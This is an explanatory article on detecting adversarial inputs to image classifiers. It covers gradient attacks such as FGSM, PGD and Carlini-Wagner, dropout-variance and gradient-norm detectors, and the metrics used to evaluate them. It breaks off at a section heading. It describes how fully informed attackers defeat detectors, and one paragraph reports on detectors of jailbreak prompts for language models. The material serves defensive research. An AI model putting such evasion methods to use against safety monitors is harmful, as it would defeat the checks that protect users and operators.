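# Detecting adversarial inputs with randomised inference and gradient norms, and what the detectors assume an attacker knows

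## What is an adversarial input, and what does a detector decide?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns images. For example, an attacker shifts the colours in a photograph of a truck by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it a frog. Researchers first tried to build networks that would still classify such images correctly. Most of those defences failed, and many researchers turned to detection, which means trying to identify and reject altered inputs without changing the network's answers.

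Some detectors use randomised inference, which means running the network several times on one input, with random changes to the input or the network, and measuring how much the output varies. Others compute a gradient norm, a single number for how steeply the network's error measure changes around the input. Published detection rates mean little unless we know what the attacker knew about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded ten recently published detection methods by designing an attack for each one.

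### From pixels to an answer

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including truck, automobile, ship and frog. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies it receives 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

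The network combines these numbers with its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to produce one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if there were only three classes and a picture of a truck had logits of 5 for truck, 3 for automobile and 1 for ship, softmax would give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, in this case truck. That probability is called the network's confidence, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

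The loss measures how badly the output fits a given label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. In the example, the loss is 0.14 for the label "truck" and 4.14 for "ship".

A gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each of a set of numbers. In training, those numbers are the network's weights. The picture stays fixed, and the training procedure uses the gradient to nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. Its 3,072 entries show which way to push each colour value to raise the loss. Detectors use both kinds of gradient. *GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020), for instance, takes the gradient with respect to the weights, much as in a training step, but keeps only its size and never updates the weights.

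### How large a change counts

Let $x$ be the original picture, $y$ its true class and $x'$ the altered picture. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls $x'$ adversarial if it is close to $x$ and the network classifies it wrongly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the particular class the attacker wants, such as frog.

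An adversarial image should be close enough to the original that a person would still see a truck. Nobody can compute that, so researchers use a distance in place of human judgement, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) explain in *Feature Squeezing*. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest distance the attacker may use. A common budget is 8/255 under the $L_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. A colour value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once. The $L_2$ norm instead measures straight-line distance, which stays small if many values change slightly, and $L_0$ counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changes.

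A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. In Xu and colleagues' attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, one built for $L_\infty$ had an $L_2$ distance of 0.368, and its largest change to any value averaged about 0.008. Another, built for $L_2$, had a smaller $L_2$ distance of 0.288, but its largest change was 0.034, slightly more than 8/255.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

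$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the input. Every colour value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 gradient entries, so thousands of invisible changes can together change the network's answer.

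The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller such steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the picture back whenever it goes outside the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point inside the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library of attacks, describes BIM as PGD under the $L_\infty$ norm without the random start.

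The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes few pixels, but by large amounts. It ranks the pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower those of the other classes, changes the highest-ranked ones, and repeats until the network outputs the target. DeepFool treats the borders between classes as flat near the image, moves towards the nearest border, and corrects the estimate until the network's output changes class.

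The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) also looks for a small change, by minimising two things together:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z$ stands for the logits and $t$ for the target class. The second term falls as the logit for frog rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once frog leads by $\kappa$. A search over the constant $c$ balances distance against success. With $\kappa = 0$, a lead doesn't reduce the term any further, so the attack produces a picture that the network only just classifies as a frog. A larger $\kappa$ makes the error more confident but requires a larger change to the picture.

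### Confident errors and borderline errors

These attacks stop at different points, which matters for detection. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack software, divides attacks into those that seek the largest error within a fixed budget and those that seek the smallest change that causes any error. PGD is a fixed-budget attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that such attacks use the whole budget, whereas C&W and its relatives usually stop short of it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes the same division and calls PGD a "maximum-confidence" attack.

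In the three-class example, a borderline error might leave truck at a logit of 5 and raise automobile to 5.1. The network then predicts automobile with a probability of 0.52, and a slight disturbance could change the prediction back to truck. A PGD attack with some of its budget left might continue until automobile is at 14 and truck at 2, where the probability of the wrong class exceeds 0.9999. By most measures of uncertainty, the network is now more confident in the wrong class than it was in the right one. A detector has no access to the true label, so GraN and similar methods compute the loss against the predicted class. That loss is 0.65 for the borderline error but about 0.00001 for the confident one, and the gradient shrinks with it.

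Experiments support this, at least for BIM. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues ran one version of BIM that stopped as soon as the network made a mistake (BIM-A) and another that continued well past that point (BIM-B). They then measured the network's uncertainty by randomised inference. On CIFAR-10, 83.4% of the BIM-A pictures gave a higher uncertainty than their originals, but only 4.0% of the BIM-B pictures did. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) reports a similar result for gradient norms, which were higher on adversarial inputs than on the originals for every attack tested except BIM-B.

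An attacker has good reason to prefer inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that a defender can undo an error that barely crosses the decision boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Tests that use only borderline attacks are therefore likely to overstate the performance of a detector that relies on the model's uncertainty.

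An attack's name is only a rough guide, though, because its settings can override the tendency. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks for high confidence, and their $L_2$ version of C&W reached a mean confidence of about 98% on CIFAR-10.

### What a detector does

A detector computes a score from the input and compares it with a threshold. If the score lies on the suspicious side of the threshold, the detector flags the input; otherwise it accepts the network's answer.

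Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues' method, is a simple first example, although it uses no randomness. The detector runs the network on the original picture and on simplified copies, one with fewer colour levels and others with the pixels smoothed. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the copy and for the original, and it takes the largest total as the score. The score ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the network is completely certain of one class for the original and a different class for a copy. The detector flags any picture whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only legitimate pictures, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. Their best CIFAR-10 detector had a threshold of 1.14 and flagged 84.5% of successful attacks. It caught all of the $L_2$ C&W pictures but only 55%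 of the BIM pictures, although both sets had a mean confidence above 95%, so confidence alone cannot determine whether an attack is caught.

Flagging an input does not recover the right answer, so someone still has to decide how to respond, and that depends on the application. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could warn its user or fall back on a safe action, as when an autonomous drone returns to its base. The operator of an online service could trace and block the client who sent the flagged input. Since a false alarm triggers the same response, the choice of threshold depends partly on how disruptive an unnecessary response would be. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random legitimate one.

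### Four kinds of input

Inputs differ both in whether an attacker altered them and in whether the network classifies them correctly, so it is too simple to describe a detector as separating attacks from everything else.

| Kind of input | Altered by an attacker? | Network's answer | What the detector should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified natural input | No | Right | Let it through |
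| Misclassified natural input | No | Wrong | Depends on the detector's purpose |
| Successful attack | Yes | Wrong | Flag it |
| Failed attack | Yes | Right | Depends on the detector's purpose |

An ordinary mistake is a natural input that the network misclassifies, including a picture spoiled by sensor noise or some other accident. The CIFAR-10 network in Carlini and Wagner's experiments was 91.5% accurate, which implies about 850 ordinary mistakes in a test set of 10,000 pictures. Xu and colleagues count any alarm on a legitimate input as an undesirable false positive. Lust and Condurache, by contrast, want to detect ordinary mistakes too. They built GraN for uses such as automated driving, where a misread road scene is dangerous whatever the cause, and they test it on misclassified natural and noisy pictures as well as on attacks.

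Papers also differ in how they treat failed attacks. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled Xu and colleagues' network on 85% of the pictures they tried, and the network still labelled the other 15% correctly after they were altered. Xu and colleagues count these failed attacks separately, because detecting them gives the operator early warning. Lust and Condurache discard them. Feinman and colleagues attack only pictures that the network had already classified correctly, arguing that nobody would bother to attack the others.

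Each of these conventions is sensible on its own, but together they can leave a test with only two of the four kinds of picture, natural ones that the network gets right and altered ones that it gets wrong. On such a test, a score that only predicts errors will look the same as one that recognises attacks.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner define three levels of knowledge, and all three concern the detector.

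An unaware attacker (Carlini and Wagner's term is "zero-knowledge") attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place. Carlini and Wagner still let this attacker make full use of the classifier's weights and gradients.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme protects the classifier and how the defender trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker usually trains a substitute detector on similar data and makes images that defeat it, hoping they will also defeat the original. They often do, a property called transferability.

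A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier, the detector and the parameters of both, and can search for a picture that fools both at once. If the detector draws random numbers for each input, the attacker knows how it draws them but not the values it will draw.

The labels for an attacker's knowledge mean different things in different papers. Carlini and Wagner credit their scheme to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper defines only perfect and limited knowledge, both with respect to the classifier. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, uses "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who has no substantial knowledge of the classifier and can only send it queries. This attacker is much weaker than Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, avoids the confusion by listing knowledge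 of the classifier and knowledge of the detector separately.

Carlini and Wagner first test the unaware attacker, since a detector that misses attacks not designed to evade it is unlikely to catch attacks that are. They then run what is in effect a detector-aware test with the fully informed attacker, using a new loss that is low when a picture both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The partly informed attacker is worth testing only if the detector stops the unaware attacker but fails against the fully informed one.

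Carlini and Wagner found that one detector's performance depended heavily on the attack and on what the attacker knew. Metzen and colleagues had built it by attaching a second network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and training it to recognise attacks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. When an attacker unaware of the detector used C&W instead, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of natural pictures. A fully informed attacker defeated it completely. The average $L_2$ change needed rose from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it, and the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals.

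## How is a detector's accuracy measured?

A detector can miss an attack or flag a legitimate input, so researchers report two rates. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector on its own, since a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

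A single accuracy figure, the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful or entirely useless. If half of the test pictures are attacks, such a detector might catch 20% of the attacks with no false alarms, or it might catch every attack but also flag 80% of the natural pictures.

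### The ROC curve and AUROC

Both rates depend on the threshold, because the detector flags every picture whose score exceeds it. Suppose a detector gives five natural pictures scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and four attacked pictures scores of 0.25, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Natural pictures flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
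| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.22 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Here the detection rate is 50% up to a false positive rate of 20%, then 75% up to 40%, and 100% after that. The area is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.85.

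Counting pairs gives the same answer. Four attacks and five natural pictures make 20 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. A tie would count as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every attack scores above every natural picture, and random scores would give about 0.5. Below 0.5, attacks tend to score lower than natural pictures.

### What a high AUROC can hide

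AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those that no operator would accept. Half of the curve describes thresholds at which the detector flags more than half of legitimate inputs.

A detector can have a higher AUROC than another but catch fewer attacks at a low false positive rate. For example, two detectors might be tested on 1,000 natural and 1,000 attacked pictures. Detector A scores 50 of the natural pictures above every attack and the other 950 below every attack, so its AUROC is 0.95. But a false positive rate of 1% allows only 10 false alarms, so the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, and the detector catches none of them. Detector B scores 600 of the attacks above every natural picture and can't tell the other 400 from natural pictures. Its AUROC is only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it catches just over 60% of attacks at a 1% false positive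 rate. This is why Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

Some real detectors behave like detector A. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks, but at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of legitimate prompts it caught only 11% of them. A slightly lower threshold, which flagged 7.6% of legitimate prompts, would have caught them all. With false positives limited to 1%, no detector that used the model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged over twelve families, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. The attackers weren't trying to evade the detectors. Tehabsim and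 colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a strict false positive rate for each family of attacks, and treating AUROC as a supplement.

With images too, AUROC can be a poor guide to how many attacks a detector catches at a low false positive rate. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to check a classifier's answers. One of their test sets was SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. There, the verifier's AUROC against a C&W attack was 0.715, but it caught only 1.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 2.4% at 5%, where flagging images at random would have caught about 5%. Against PGD, the AUROC was only somewhat higher, at 0.808, but the verifier caught 24.8% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

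### Setting the threshold

Running a detector requires choosing a threshold. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts detectors built for one classifier to work with another. Its average AUROC was 0.877, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it sorted only 70.8% of inputs correctly.

A common alternative, which Xu and colleagues used for feature squeezing, is to set the threshold using legitimate inputs alone. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, set aside $n$ legitimate inputs that played no part in building the detector. They sort the scores of these inputs from lowest to highest and use the score at position

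$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 inputs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 191st score, which leaves nine scores above it. With a target of 1% it is the 199th, so the threshold depends on the two or three most unusual pictures in the set. With fewer than 99 inputs, the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list. Measuring performance at a 1% false positive rate therefore takes far more legitimate data than measuring it at 5%.

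The rule also assumes that later inputs resemble those used to set the threshold, which often isn't true. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, but the detector flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

Papers differ in how they count false positives. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) sets the threshold so that correctly classified inputs that the detector rejects make up at most 10% of all unaltered inputs. Rejected unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong don't count towards this limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, suggests plotting how accuracy on unaltered inputs falls as the threshold becomes stricter, since a defence that greatly reduces that accuracy may not be worth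 having if attacks are rare.

### How many alarms are real

The rarity of attacks also determines how much an alarm means. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are legitimate. The detector flags 99 of the attacks and 999 of the legitimate inputs, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real:

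$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

About 9% of alarms are real, and a person who checked all of them would look at eleven inputs for every attack found.

Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly helps, because only 100 of the 1,099 alarms, still about 9%, would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms are real. When attacks are rare, an operator therefore gains much more from lowering the false positive rate than from raising the detection rate by the last few percentage points. This problem doesn't show up on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate inputs, because 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

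### Which pictures go into the test

Several choices in Lust and Condurache's tests of GraN, their gradient-norm detector, affect its score. On CIFAR-10, they started with the test pictures that their network classified correctly, 87.47% of the total. They ran five attacks on each picture and kept only the altered versions that the network misclassified. For each attack, they combined these with correctly classified natural pictures and deleted the surplus so that both classes were the same size. They then trained the detector on 80% of this set and tested it on the remaining 20%. They reported only AUROC.

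Leaving ordinary mistakes out of the attack sets can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. For example, a detector might flag 1% of the natural pictures that this network gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. A test without ordinary mistakes would give a false positive rate of 1%. But the network gets only 87.47% of natural pictures right, so the rate over all of them would be 0.8747 × 1% + 0.1253 × 60%, or about 8.4%. Lust and Condurache want a detector to flag ordinary mistakes, so they test them as a separate class.

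That separate test also shows why a researcher might prefer AUROC. The network made about 1,250 mistakes on CIFAR-10. After balancing and splitting, the test set would contain only about 250 correctly classified pictures, so a 1% false positive rate would depend on two or three of them. AUROC uses every pair of pictures and is much less sensitive to a few unusual pictures.

Discarding failed attacks barely changes the measured detection rate when nearly every attack succeeds, but it can change it greatly when the classifier was trained to resist attacks. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked pictures with correct labels, correctly classify more than half of attacked pictures on CIFAR-10. Suppose such a network classifies 55 of 100 attacked pictures correctly and a detector flags only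 the other 45. The detection rate is 100% if only successful attacks count, but 45% if all attacked pictures count, even though the system made no errors.

Using equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs affects accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct, but not AUROC or the true and false positive rates, because each rate uses only one class.

Of these choices, training and testing on the same attack probably inflates the score most. GraN's last step is a logistic regression, a simple model that turns the gradient sizes from the network's layers into a probability, and Lust and Condurache fitted a new one for each attack. One version could learn to flag large gradients, which suits borderline errors, and another to flag very small ones, which suits confident errors. Each could score well on its own attack and badly on the other. A defender rarely knows which attack to expect,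 so a score from matched training and testing is better treated as an upper limit on accuracy in practice.

A detector can also score well because of a quirk in the dataset. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that breaks each picture into a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. On MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, the last patterns had much larger weights in attacked pictures than in natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the black border around each digit, where natural pixels are almost always exactly zero and a typical attack makes some slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between natural and attacked pictures. They recommend against evaluating a detector on MNIST alone.

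### Attacks the detector has not seen

Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish supervised detectors, whose training includes adversarial inputs, from unsupervised ones, which learn only from normal data. Yun and colleagues' detector is unsupervised, so every attack is new to it. To test a supervised detector on new attacks, researchers have to keep some attacks out of the training data, and the result depends on how different those attacks are from the ones used in training.

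Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier only on PGD attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They then tested it on PGD and on three attacks it had not been trained on, all aimed at both the verifier and the classifier. The first was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second used PGD to refine images from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The third was a C&W attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. STL-10 is a set of photographs with far fewer labelled examples than CIFAR-10.

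| Attack | In training? | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | Yes | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| APGD, $L_\infty$ | No | 38.6% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| AutoAttack and PGD, $L_\infty$ | No | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| C&W, $L_2$ | No | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The two unseen $L_\infty$ attacks are close relatives of PGD with the same budget, so the nearly identical results are weak evidence that the verifier can handle new attacks. The C&W attack is a harder test, and the verifier almost completely failed it on two of the three datasets. But this attack also had a bigger budget. The most the $L_\infty$ attacks could do to a CIFAR-10 picture was shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, while the C&W attack was allowed 3.0. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar norm from that of a bigger budget.

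### Scores that count rejection as success

A detector doesn't have to catch an altered picture that the classifier gets right anyway. Some researchers therefore score the classifier and detector together. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes $\bot$ for a rejection and defines the error of the combined system $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

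where $\hat{x}$ is any version of the picture within the budget. A picture counts as safe only if the system accepts the original and classifies it correctly, and also either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version. The condition on the original stops a system from earning a perfect score by rejecting everything.

For example, a classifier might get 92 of 100 pictures right, and the detector might wrongly reject 4 of those, leaving 88. If an attack finds altered versions of 28 of the 88 that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, the combined accuracy is 60%. This estimate is optimistic, because Tramèr's definition covers every possible alteration and the researcher has tried only some. It also doesn't show how much the detector contributes. If the classifier alone withstood the attacks on 55 pictures, the detector raised the accuracy by only five percentage points.

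*GAT* (2019) reports two numbers, accuracy and error. Accuracy is the share of natural inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and error is the share of altered inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. Because the system can reject inputs, the two no longer add up to 100%.

None of these measures penalises a detector for rejecting an altered input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty that depends on how far the altered input is from the original. This makes sense if slight changes often have innocent causes, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that in some settings a system must still classify simple noisy inputs correctly. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* raises a security concern about rejection: a detector designed to reject every adversarial input is vulnerable to an attacker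 who wants every input rejected.

### The budget and the attacker behind a detection rate

Tramèr uses two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10 to show how much an accuracy figure depends on the perturbation budget. The first is that a classifier is 90% accurate against any $L_\infty$ change of up to 4/255. The second is that a classifier that can also reject inputs has a combined accuracy of 90% at 8/255. Experts would doubt the first claim, since the best published figure at the time was about 79%. The second is harder to judge, because many researchers assume that detection is easier than classification. Tramèr proves that anyone with the second defence could in principle build the first, although the resulting classifier would be far too slow to use. The second claim therefore deserves as much suspicion as the first, and a figure of 90% can't be judged without its budget.

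A budget can also hide how poorly a detector performs against an informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner tested a method by Grosse and colleagues, who retrain the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of attacks by an unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner set no fixed budget for the fully informed attacker, who succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. With a cap of 2.1, some of those attacks would probably have failed, and the detector would have looked partly effective.

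Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked several older detectors directly. The simplest flags pictures on which the classifier has low confidence. On CIFAR-10, an attack designed against that confidence score reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.027, so the classifier was almost always more confident about an attacked picture than a natural one. Under the same kind of attack, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.79 but missed 57% of successful attacks.

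A high detection rate can also mean that the attack was weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, check that every altered picture stays within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds. In their *GraphRectify* experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 9% under attack. They take this as confirmation that weak attacks don't explain the detector's scores, but the drop shows only that the attacks fooled the classifier. Every attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and an attack that put more weight on evasion might have escaped detection more often.

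## What does randomising the network itself reveal?

A network that has learned to recognise trucks well should still recognise one when some of its internal units are switched off. Its answer for an attacked picture may be less stable, because the wrong answer depends on many tiny changes that the attacker chose to suit one particular network. Feinman and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It switches off random units, runs the picture through the rest of the network, repeats this many times and measures how much the answers differ.

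### Dropout and the variance score

The switching-off is called dropout. It began as a training technique that stops a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. On each run, dropout sets the output of every unit in certain layers to zero with a fixed probability, often one half. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, so that the network always gives the same answer to the same picture. The detector leaves it on and works in four steps:

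1. Run the picture $x$ through the network $L$ times, dropping a new random set of units each time.
2. Record the list of class probabilities from each run, $F_1(x), \dots, F_L(x)$.
3. Compute the uncertainty score $U(x)$ from these lists.
4. Flag the picture if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The score is the mean squared length of the lists minus the squared length of their mean:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_i(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i(x)\right\|_2^2$$

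This equals the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Suppose three runs of a two-class network give (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Their squared lengths are 0.82, 0.68 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.673. The mean list is (0.567, 0.433), which has a squared length of 0.509, so $U$ is about 0.164, whereas three identical lists would give 0.

Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs per picture and averaged the variances over the classes. With ten classes, this makes every score ten times smaller than the sum would be but doesn't change the ranking of pictures. Carlini and Wagner used the sum, with a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST. This threshold is strict, because $U$ can reach it even when every run predicts the same class. For example, $U$ is 0.02 if half of the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.7, 0.3).

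Layers before the first dropout layer need to run only once per picture, even when the detector uses thirty or fifty runs. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, dropout acted only after the last pooling layer, near the end of the network. That saves computation, but it also means that all the random versions share the same early layers and any errors those layers introduce. The detector also needs a network trained with dropout. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, calls this a severe limitation because newer training methods had begun to replace dropout.

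### Why the versions should disagree about an attack

Feinman and colleagues justify the score with a result by Gal and Ghahramani, who showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. The posterior gives higher probability to weights that fit the training data well. Networks with such weights should give similar outputs for pictures that resemble the training data, but their outputs may differ for other pictures. Each dropout run acts as a rough sample from this distribution.

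The argument also depends on attacked images being unlike the training data. Feinman and colleagues assume that natural images fill only a thin region, often called a manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values, and that attacks push images out of that region.

To check whether random changes have the same effect, they also added random noise of the same size to each picture. On CIFAR-10, the network was more uncertain about the attacked version than the noisy version for 88% of C&W pictures and 68% of FGSM pictures. For BIM-B, the attack that continues well past the first mistake, the figure was only 3.6%. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, saw less difference between attacks and noise. Their Bayesian networks were uncertain about attacked pictures but behaved similarly on noisy ones.

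The AUROC figures that Feinman and colleagues report, 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, come from a logistic regression that combines dropout uncertainty with a density estimate, so they don't show how well dropout works alone. The density estimate measures how close a picture's values in the last hidden layer are to those of training pictures in the predicted class. Against BIM-B on CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached 0.954. The density estimate fell on 98.8% of those pictures, but uncertainty rarely rose, so rising uncertainty can't explain the result.

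Carlini and Wagner tested the two parts separately. The density estimate was useless against their own attack on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the attacked pictures had a higher density than their originals. The dropout score did much better, as described below.

### Entropy and mutual information

Variance is only one way to measure uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare it with two others, both based on entropy. The entropy of a list of probabilities $p$ is

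$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. With two classes, the maximum is 0.693.

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean list $\bar{p}$, taken over all the runs. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(p_i)$$

Mutual information estimates how much we would learn about the network's weights if someone told us the picture's true label. If each run makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ, the label would show which runs were right, so mutual information is high. If every run gives the same probabilities, it is zero.

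| Three runs | $U$ | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 0.4) | 0.164 | 0.684 | 0.185 |
| (0.57, 0.43) each time | 0 | 0.683 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) each time | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have almost the same predictive entropy for different reasons. In the first, the versions of the network disagree, while in the second they agree that the picture is ambiguous, as they might for a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The first kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and the second is called aleatoric, meaning it is inherent in the data. Smith and Gal argue that a detector should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, since an ambiguous digit isn't an attack but a detector based on predictive entropy would flag it.

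They tested this on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels lays one digit over the other and produces an image unlike any real digit. Blending the two digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produces a plausible digit somewhere between the two. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information rose sharply for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the plausible ones.

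Smith and Gal also show that the variance score is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. This may be why Feinman and colleagues' score works as well as it does, although they didn't derive it from mutual information. The two scores are close in the first row of the table, at 0.164 and 0.185.

The third row is a problem for all three measures. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it is low whenever the average prediction is confident, even if an attack has made that prediction wrong.

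### When every version is confidently wrong

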